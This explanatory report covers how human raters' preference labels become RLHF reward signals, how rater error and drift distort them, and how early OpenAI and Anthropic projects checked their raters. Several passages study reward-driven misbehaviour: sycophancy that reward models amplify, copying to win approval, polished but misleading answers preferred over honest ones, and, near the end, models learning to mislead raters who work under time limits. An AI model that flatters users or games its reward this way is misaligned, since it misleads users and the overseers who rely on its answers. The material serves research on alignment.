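# How Human Raters Shape the Reward Signal in AI Training, and How Changes in Their Judgement Are Detected

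## How ratings become a reward, and what rater errors do to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers use it mainly for large language models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time. A language model trained only on large collections of text can continue almost any passage, but many of its answers are unhelpful, false or harmful, and there is no formula a computer could use to check whether an answer is good. People can often tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written the better one. RLHF turns many such comparisons into a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly.

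Raters make the comparisons, usually for pay and often through an outside vendor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks. Language model developers then adopted the method, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that became the pattern for later assistants.

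Raters' choices define the reward, so a change in how they choose changes the training target. Raters may be careless, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject. They may grow stricter or more lenient over the months, or a vendor may replace them. Some of these changes do little harm, while others reverse the reward, and a small worked example can show which.

### From a judgement to a trained model

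Before any rating starts, developers usually fine-tune the language model on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

Then comes the collection of preference labels. The policy produces two answers to the same prompt, a rater decides which is better, and the recorded decision is one preference label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, print a real pair. Someone had asked who the South African president was. One model replied with nothing but a name, Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The rater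 chose the Ramaphosa answer. This pair can serve as the running example, with one feature to keep in mind: the correct answer hedges, and the wrong one sounds sure of itself. (All the scores attached to it below are invented for the arithmetic.)

Some projects ask raters how much better the preferred response is. Developers commonly reduce this grade to a plain choice before training. Lambert reports this of an early eight-point scale in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that reducing the grades wastes information, and they fit the grades directly. The plain choice is enough for what follows.

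The next step is to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer to any prompt a single number. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in a new one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

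P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Chess ratings similarly convert the gap in points between two players into the odds of a win. If the correct answer has a true score advantage of 1, it wins σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons. The formula treats the other 26.9% as ordinary variation in judgement.

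Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labels. If many raters judge a single pair and the correct answer wins a share p of the comparisons, its best-fitting advantage in score is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds of winning. A share of 73.1% gives an advantage of 1. As Liu and colleagues point out, the labels determine only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score would not change any prediction. The formula also assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, which is rarely true of a real workforce.

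In the last step, developers train the policy to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal as the average reward minus β times a distance between the new policy and the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy produces, where π(y) is an answer's probability under the new policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those the raters judged, so without the penalty the policy would end up producing answers whose high scores mean little. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

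The policy that does best on this goal has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

At the best policy, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another does not improve the expected reward minus the penalty. Adding probability to answer y raises the expected reward by r(y) per unit of probability, and raises the penalty by β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The difference between these two increases must therefore be equal for all answers, and solving for π(y) gives the exponential formula.

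Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(advantage / β). With an advantage of 1 and β = 0.5, that is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the starting policy gave the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers equal probability, the trained policy chooses Ramaphosa 88% of the time. These figures describe an ideal case, because real training only approaches this optimum and a real reward model has to fit thousands of different pairs at once. Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy on the labels themselves, with the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. In both methods, rater errors enter through the labels and affect the policy in the same way.

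### Random error: the order survives, the signal shrinks

Suppose that raters, at random, record the opposite of what they meant on one label in five. The correct answer now wins if a rater favours it and records that faithfully, or favours the wrong answer and mislabels it. This happens 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 63.9% of the time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives the general form, qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ), where Δ is the true advantage and q is the chance that the rater reports the label the scores imply.

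A win rate of 63.9% corresponds to a learned advantage of about 0.57 instead of 1. The correct answer still scores higher, but the policy's odds of choosing it grow by a factor of about 3.1 rather than 7.4. A policy that starts at even odds ends up choosing the correct answer 76% of the time, down from 88%.

Lowering β, so that the policy moves further for each point of reward, would not repair this, because flips shrink large advantages proportionally more than small ones. An advantage of 3 falls to about 1.2. However large the true gap, the correct answer can win at most 80% of the recorded comparisons, so no learned advantage can exceed ln(4), about 1.39. The learned reward therefore understates the difference between a disastrous answer and a poor one.

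A developer who knew the error rate could make a better repair by building it into the formula. Christiano and colleagues used a guess in 2017. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, because people keep making some mistakes however obvious the difference is. Random answers are wrong half the time, so this amounts to 5% of labels being flipped. Statistical models of each rater's reliability can estimate such rates from the labels.

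The other remedy for random error is to collect more labels. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the gap between the win rate and 50% shrinks to 60% of its size, from 23.1 percentage points to 13.9. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap, so about 2.8 times as many are needed. If 45% are flipped, about 100 times as many are needed.

Experiments with artificial flips mostly bear this out. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model, the largest with seven billion parameters. They report that accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks a pair in the right order, held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. But at 30% flips the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the worst-case loss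 of about a fifth is large on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The change in predicted probabilities is more telling. They moved towards one half as the flips increased, just as 73.1% falls to 63.9% in the example. Accuracy misses most of this weakening because it measures only the order of two scores, whereas policy training depends on the size of the gap between them.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how noise affects the trained policy. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points; above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels are random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined the value of having more labels. Its experiments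 drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them contradicted the true scores. Performance followed much the same trend as with perfect labels, though less tightly. The paper's theory predicts that trend under noise only when there are more comparisons.

### Systematic error: the order can reverse

Rater errors can be systematic rather than random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and experiments with raters under time limits point to systematic errors in people's judgements. Suppose every rater gives the flat "Jacob Zuma" reply 2 extra points for sounding sure. The correct answer's advantage then falls from 1 to −1, and it wins only 26.9% of comparisons. The reward model fits these labels as well as it fitted the unbiased ones. With β = 0.5, the policy's odds of giving the correct answer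 fall to about 0.14 times their starting value, so a policy that began equally likely to give either answer ends up choosing Ramaphosa 12% of the time.

Collecting more labels would make a developer more certain of the wrong conclusion. With 100 labels on the pair, the developer would estimate an advantage of −1, with a margin of error of about ±0.44. With 10,000 labels, the margin would shrink to about ±0.044, but the estimate would still be 2 points from the true value.

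How much the error reduces correctness depends on which answers have the favoured feature. If the policy can also produce a correct answer in a confident tone, that answer earns 3 points, compared with 2 for the confident wrong one, and training pushes the policy towards it. The policy's tone becomes more confident, but its answers stay mostly correct. Most of the harm occurs on questions where its correct answers are hesitant.

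Sycophancy is the habit of affirming whatever the user seems to think, and an answer that affirms a false belief is wrong by definition. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this case. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can tilt the reward towards agreement, and the tilt depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in those comparisons. Raters who mildly prefer agreement in most pairs and firmly reject it in a few may therefore produce no tilt. Where a tilt exists, training against the reward amplifies it by an amount that depends on the starting policy. Under the 0.14 factor in the running example, a policy that gives the correct answer 99% of the time drops to about 93%, while one that starts at 50% drops to 12%.

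Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user puts forward a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others. The experiment measured reward models, so it does not establish that raters caused the higher scores for agreement. The researchers guess that supportive answers may feel better to raters, or that raters may share the user's misconception. If raters do share it, the effect should be strongest when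 the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests both random and length-dependent errors on a small open model trained with DPO on a public set of Anthropic's preference labels. The model ranked 63.3% of held-out pairs correctly when trained on clean labels, and 62.9% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random. When the same share was flipped according to length, so that shorter answers tended to win, accuracy fell to 54.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not fall steadily as length-dependent flips increased (it was 51.7% with 10% flipped), so each figure is uncertain by a few points, but the gap between the two kinds of error was wide at every rate tested. A rival method designed to withstand noisy labels did well with random flips but fell to 49.2% with 20% length-dependent flips.

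*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* had reached the opposite conclusion, that the rate of noise matters but its type does not. It compared three types of noise and found that each did about the same harm. That finding evidently does not apply to errors that depend on a feature of the answer.

### When only some of the labels have shifted

Raters seldom all change their judgement at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of a gradual change. If an answer wins with probability p₀ under ordinary conditions and p₀ + δ under shifted ones, and a share f of the labels comes from shifted conditions, the reward model is fitted to a win rate of p₀ + fδ. They are concerned that raters under sustained strain might come to favour soothing answers, but the formula holds for any cause.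 The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and does not measure the effect in real training.

In the running example, p₀ is 73.1% and δ is −46.2 percentage points. The table shows the results for the pair as the share of confidence-favouring labels rises from 0% to 100%, with β = 0.5. The last column gives the chance that two raters drawn independently from the mixed pool make the same choice.

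| Share of shifted labels | Correct answer wins | Learned advantage | Policy's odds multiplied by | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 7.4 | 60.7% |
| 0.25 | 61.6% | 0.47 | 2.6 | 52.7% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.00 | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.4% | −0.47 | 0.39 | 52.7% |
| 1 | 26.9% | −1.00 | 0.14 | 60.7% |

When more than half the labels come from shifted raters, the majority preference reverses and the policy learns to prefer the wrong answer. Below that share, the shift only weakens the reward, much as random error does. The threshold is one half here because shifted raters choose the wrong answer exactly as often as the others choose the right one. If the bonus for confidence were 4 points instead of 2, the threshold would be about a third of the labels, and at 1.5 points it would be about two thirds.

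Two independent raters agree if both choose the correct answer or both choose the wrong one, so they agree 0.731² + 0.269² = 60.7% of the time. A complete reversal in their judgement swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. Halfway through the reversal, agreement drops to 50%, and a project that checked at that moment would have a warning. But as agreement climbed back to its old level, the project might well conclude that the problem had gone away. If whole batches switch at once, agreement doesn't dip at all, because either both people judging a given item have switched or neither has.

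Majority voting makes labels less accurate once raters' judgement has reversed. Taking the majority of three raters raises the share of correct labels from 73.1% to 82.2% while judgement is sound, but lowers it from 26.9% to 17.8% after the reversal. Discarding labels that disagree with the majority also does harm after the reversal, because the dissenting raters are then usually right.

Large numbers of raters also protect a project less than one might expect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the judgements within each group, carry about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is their illustration, and nobody has measured the true correlation among RLHF raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

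When 20% of the labels come from raters who favour confidence, the correct answer wins 63.9% of the time, which is the same rate that 20% random flips produce. No number of labels on this one pair can separate the two explanations. A developer who suspects that some raters favour confidence can separate them using pairs where the correct answer is also the confident one. On those pairs, random flips again give 63.9%, while the mixture of raters gives 77.5%. The task is harder without that specific suspicion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters, and that this requires rankings of three or more answers.

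### Four changes that look alike

Such mixtures can easily arise in commercial data collection. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, use the early weeks to calibrate, and expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers also want labels on answers from the current version of their model, so raters see different answers as the model improves.

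Suppose the correct answer wins 73% of comparisons on one type of question in the first week and 60% in the last. The advantage that the reward model learns for the correct answer would fall from 1 to about 0.4. At least four different causes could produce this drop.

In rater drift, the same people come to judge the same material differently. For example, each of them might now give 0.6 points for a confident tone. In rater turnover, no individual rater's judgement has changed, but newcomers who give 2 points for confidence supply 29% of the labels. Changed instructions could have the same effect if a revised guideline asks for decisive answers and the raters follow it. The remaining possibility is that the model's outputs have changed. In that case, the raters and instructions are the same, but the newer model's wrong answers are less bad than the old ones, so the true advantage is 0.4.

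These call for different responses. If the outputs have changed, the labels are sound and the reward model should follow them. A new instruction may have changed the labels as the developer intended, but labels from before and after it measure different things and need some correction before they are pooled. Drift can come from fatigue or from raters getting better at a hard task. With turnover, the developer has to decide which group of raters to trust.

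They can be separated by holding three things constant and varying the fourth. If the original raters judge the first-week pairs again under the first-week instructions and choose differently, their judgement has drifted. Giving those pairs to veterans and newcomers at the same time shows the effect of turnover, and giving them to comparable groups under the old and new guidelines isolates the effect of the wording. If the old pairs still come out at 73% on every test, the change comes from the new answers. These tests are possible only if somebody kept the old pairs, the rater identities and the dated instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to outside analysis often lack reliable rater identities and seldom include full records of who received which task. Their test for drift counts only shifts that remain after accounting for topic, model version and changes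 to the guidelines.

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that preferences "drift during and after labeling" and that laboratories normally don't release their instructions to raters. Without them, outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour matches what the raters were supposed to reward.

### What agreement and consistency can reveal

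Projects that monitor their raters mostly rely on three statistics. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. Shen and colleagues cite 76% for an early summarisation project and 73% for a general instruction-following one. If every pair of answers were equally hard to compare, 73% agreement would mean that raters choose the more popular answer about 84% of the time. Percent agreement does not show whether that answer is better. Low agreement can come from carelessness, vague instructions, honest differences of taste, or answers of nearly equal quality, so a drop may only mean that the model's two answers have become harder to tell apart.

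Percent agreement also flatters raters when one verdict dominates. Two people who each flag 5% of answers as harmful, picking them blindly, will agree on 90.5% of items. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual proportion of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the blind flaggers. In the running example, if the correct answer appears on the left or right at random and raters record a side, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.607 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.21. Kappa is the same after the reversal, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for a bias that all the raters share. Its value also depends on how the project codes the labels.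 If raters' choices are coded as "correct" and "wrong" instead of left and right, chance agreement on this pair is 60.7% and kappa is zero, even though the judgements are the same.

Test–retest consistency is the share of items on which one rater makes the same choice on two occasions. It is the only one of these measures that follows an individual through time. A rater in the example repeats the earlier choice 60.7% of the time if both occasions fall before the shift or both fall after it. The figure drops to 39.3% if one falls on each side, so repeat ratings from before and after the shift reveal a drift that agreement between raters would miss. The rater may remember the earlier answer if the gap is too short, but a long gap makes drift harder to separate from ordinary inconsistency. A rater with a fixed bias can score 100%. The measure also can't detect the effects of turnover, because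 new raters have no earlier ratings to repeat.

Comparing raters' consistency with themselves to their agreement with each other helps separate differences of opinion from noise. Raters who repeat their own choices 90% of the time but match their colleagues on only 60% of items hold stable but different views, and averaging over more people will blend those views into a compromise. If both figures are near 60%, the disagreement is mostly noise within each person, and more labels will help.

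## Summaries and assistants, 2019–2022: how the first projects chose and checked their raters

Two years after the work on simulated robots and Atari games, OpenAI applied the method to prose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Two tasks involved continuing a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail, and about 5,000 human choices were enough for these. The other two involved summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles and Reddit posts. On the summaries, the raters' choices led to a result the researchers had not wanted.

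### 2019: raters who rewarded copying

Raters hired through the data company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions were a few lines long and defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information not in the text. The researchers added about 100 worked examples. The instructions had no rule about marking a summary down for copying from the text.

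After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It did show some skill in choosing what to copy. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words in 78% of cases, but in only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:", which would make a poor start to a summary.

Three raters compared the model's summary with one written by a person for each of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles. The majority preferred the model's summary on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. A cruder method, copying the first three sentences, beat the trained model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

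Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, its copied summaries were true, and the raters' choices reinforced the copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model contained only supported statements, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. On this explanation, the raters followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

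That does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries by people. The other explanation is that the raters took a shortcut. Copying is very easy to spot, so raters who mainly looked for it could work quickly. The researchers inferred this from the raters' choices, without watching or timing them at work. If the researchers were right, the error was systematic, and more labels from the same raters would only have reinforced it.

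Scale's quality control was ill-suited to catching such a shortcut. A few trusted raters labelled a large set of items, and Scale kept those on which several agreed. It then mixed these test items into the freelancers' work and dropped those who did badly. The test would not have caught a habit that the trusted raters shared. The test items also came from the model before training, so they became distinguishable from the real work as the model changed.

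The researchers measured agreement only afterwards, on 100 items per task. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, and a researcher and a rater did so 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (These are the figures in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for researchers and raters, a number that the appendix assigns to pairs of raters.)

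Raters were harder to check because Scale returned labels during training, and the reward model was updated with them at intervals. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have affected the reward. Drops in quality were often discovered only after a training run had ended, sometimes long after.

An earlier version of the project asked for scores from 1 to 10, and those scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing samples. Choosing between answers avoids this problem because a rater who becomes harsher about everything still puts the answers in the same order, but it doesn't help if the rater starts to value different things.

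In one run on the cheerful-continuation task, a programming error reversed the reward. Raters correctly gave very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any rater halt a run, as workers can on a Toyota assembly line.

### 2020: paid training, a chat room and a check for drift

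OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the raters had considered the earlier summaries good, but that they were "fairly low-quality according to the researchers". They defined the new task as producing summaries that the researchers would judge to be good. The raters' job was to apply that standard to more summaries than the researchers had time to judge themselves.

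The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters, talked through the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group recruited from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

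Several changes helped keep raters from taking shortcuts. OpenAI paid them by the hour, not by the comparison. Before seeing the original post, raters had to write down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. The researchers collected labels in large batches and trained models between batches, so they had time to check the labels before using them.

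The team also kept in touch with the raters through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so the team could compare raters and show them where they differed. The team dismissed the weakest performers. All this took thousands of rater hours and a lot of the researchers' time.

Agreement between raters and researchers rose sharply. On pairs of summaries from a single model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference is within the noise, so raters matched a researcher's judgements about as well as another researcher did. Over the whole training set, which included harder and easier pairs, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

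The 2019 figures come from choices among four summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, and the 2020 figures from choices between two, where it would give 50%. Correcting both for chance, as kappa does, makes them roughly comparable. Agreement between researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. Agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 (or 0.28, if the number in the 2019 paper's main text is correct) to 0.54. The summaries differed between the projects, but the raters and how OpenAI managed them probably explain why only agreement with raters rose so much.

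The raters' taste in summaries changed too. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries simply copied from Reddit posts did poorly. The material may explain part of the reversal, since the researchers had removed very short human summaries, which were often bad.

For news articles, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences to the published summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average against 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgements and picked out 20 that strongly favoured the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the published summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable, so some of the apparent shortcut-taking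 in 2019 may have been sound judgement about poor reference summaries.

The remaining disagreement looked largely like random error. The majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from details one of them had missed, although discussion also tends to bring people's views together.

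The 2020 team also checked for what they called "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the raters' criteria that could come from new people joining or from existing raters gaining experience. In most batches they included some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a baseline model trained to imitate them, and tracked how often raters preferred each kind. The rates stayed roughly constant, within noise.

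This check takes little effort, and it can reveal a change that agreement statistics miss, because it measures how often each side wins. But it will miss a change if raters begin to reward a feature that the baseline's summaries and the human ones have in equal measure. Small shifts are also hard to see, because with 400 comparisons in a batch, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The paper gives no figures for the check, and the team replaced the baseline model several times, so the comparison was not the same throughout.

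### InstructGPT: a screening test and a second group of raters

With InstructGPT, OpenAI went from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask for, including sensitive subjects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a screening test in four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive passages, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
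- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a grade of 6 on the written answers, but they did not apply these limits strictly and used their own judgement to make the final choice.

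The raters who passed the screening test and produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, and the gap between the groups is larger than the margins of error. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it. The test selected people for sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with researchers, neither of which necessarily makes a group more uniform. Both figures measure only how often raters agreed with each other, so they can't show which group judged better.

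The second group, raters who had not helped train InstructGPT, tested whether the model had learned the quirks of those who had. If it had, the new raters should have liked it less than the training raters did. Both groups preferred it to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate.

A further test split the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four and tested it on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. This drop of 2.8 percentage points is the closest these papers come to measuring the effect of rater turnover. It suggests that replacing raters does little harm when the newcomers have passed the same test and work under the same guidance. It gives no estimate for a new vendor, or for a workforce with different expertise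 or less time.

The instructions changed during the project as the team clarified wording and reconsidered what it wanted to measure. The largest difference was between training and final evaluation. Raters were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could therefore choose one answer in training and the other in evaluation when comparing the same pair.

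One side effect may have come from raters following an instruction well. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned to reward it too. In the Ramaphosa example, by contrast, confidence earned the bonus. Measuring agreement between raters and researchers would not have revealed the effect, since both were working from the same guidance.

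To limit costs, the projects usually had only one rater judge each comparison, so disagreements between raters could not be detected in most of the training data.

### Anthropic's assistant: spot checks of writing

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a lighter process for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for work paid by the task, and the rest came from Upwork.

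The team chose raters by the quality of their conversations rather than their labels. It looked at the roughly 20 most prolific people, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It assumed that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge replies well. Raters mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

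Bai and colleagues measured agreement in retrospect, on about 320 comparisons, and found that researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. The margin of error is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 63% and 77%. However, the task was harder, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

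| Project | Who was compared | On what | Agreement | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with raters | Best of four Reddit summaries | 38% (main text: 46%) | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Best of four Reddit summaries | 61% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with raters | Pairs of summaries from one model | 77% | 50% |
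| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Pairs of summaries from one model | 73% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | Answers to varied prompts | 72.6% | 50% without ties |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | Answers to varied prompts | 77.3% | 50% without ties |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | Replies in open conversation | About 63% | 50% |

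Developers often check raters by sending everyone the same items, with "golden" labels that researchers have settled in advance. This did not suit free conversation at Anthropic because each rater's conversation was different. The team tried having raters review each other's choices, but those who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the replies they chose between were harder to tell apart. Raters' skill at reviewing also did not match the researchers' own spot checks.

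Despite all this, the project's own raters clearly preferred its final models to the one that training had started from. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more than the raters did. One would expect this if much of the raters' error was random, since a reward model averages over many people's choices.

Some errors were systematic. Raters often preferred replies with broken web links, even though the instructions warned that the model invented links. Spot-checking a rater's own writing would not reveal this habit. On a separate set of test questions, the reward model ranked 86% of pairs correctly but was confidently wrong on three. In each of these, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. The worst such answer gave the wrong number of electors in US presidential elections. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer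 by hand, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, so the error may owe as much to unfamiliar material as to the raters.

### Good raters at the start, unknown raters later

Screening tests and agreement rates don't establish that raters were still applying the same standard at the end of a project. A screening test measures how well a candidate judges on the day, and an agreement rate covers a particular set of items, usually pooled over weeks or months. The 2020 team kept measuring its raters' agreement with researchers during the project and repeated its baseline comparison from batch to batch. Neither of the 2022 teams describes repeating such a check.

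Over about five weeks, Anthropic replaced its models roughly weekly, and the mix of raters changed too. The final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on replies from the earliest models, 70% on those from an intermediate stage and 67% on those from the last. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to better replies being harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but the change in raters could also explain it.

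The same uncertainty affects one of the paper's main results, that fresh labels on the newest models' replies lead to a better assistant. In an experiment, Anthropic trained one policy on early labels and another on an equal number drawn from all three stages, with the same training settings, and raters preferred the second. But the experiment did not control for who supplied the labels, and the researchers say that rater quality probably improved during the project.

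They also found a possible shift in judgement. Scores for a model without RLHF training were closer together than similar scores in an earlier Anthropic study. The team attributed this mainly to a change in how it sampled replies, but said that the pool of raters might also have changed, or that raters might have come to expect more after working with better models. Without a fixed set of old replies to judge again, the team could not tell how much each had contributed.

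Less is public about how developers check their raters today. Lambert describes six-week contracts with a calibration period, which broadly resemble the 2020 routine. Where open datasets lack reliable rater identities, outsiders cannot train a reward model on some groups of raters and test it on another, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The 2020 drift check needs only dated batches and the same comparison repeated in each, and a developer could continue it from one contract to the next.

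## Raters with three to ten minutes: approval rises while accuracy does not

OpenAI and Anthropic judged their raters mainly by agreement, which can't show whether a rater is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers. They measured how often raters approved a policy's output, how often the output was correct, and how often raters approved something wrong, both before and after RLHF. In all three set-ups, approval rose and correctness barely changed, while the raters made more mistakes. Other researchers later found serious flaws in the training, which limit what the result can support.

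### Being correct, looking correct and scoring well

Wen and colleagues define three rewards. The oracle reward, R*, measures what the developer wants, which in their experiments is a correct output. Determining it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every training example. The human reward is an individual rater's judgement under a time limit. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training increases, normally the output of a reward model.

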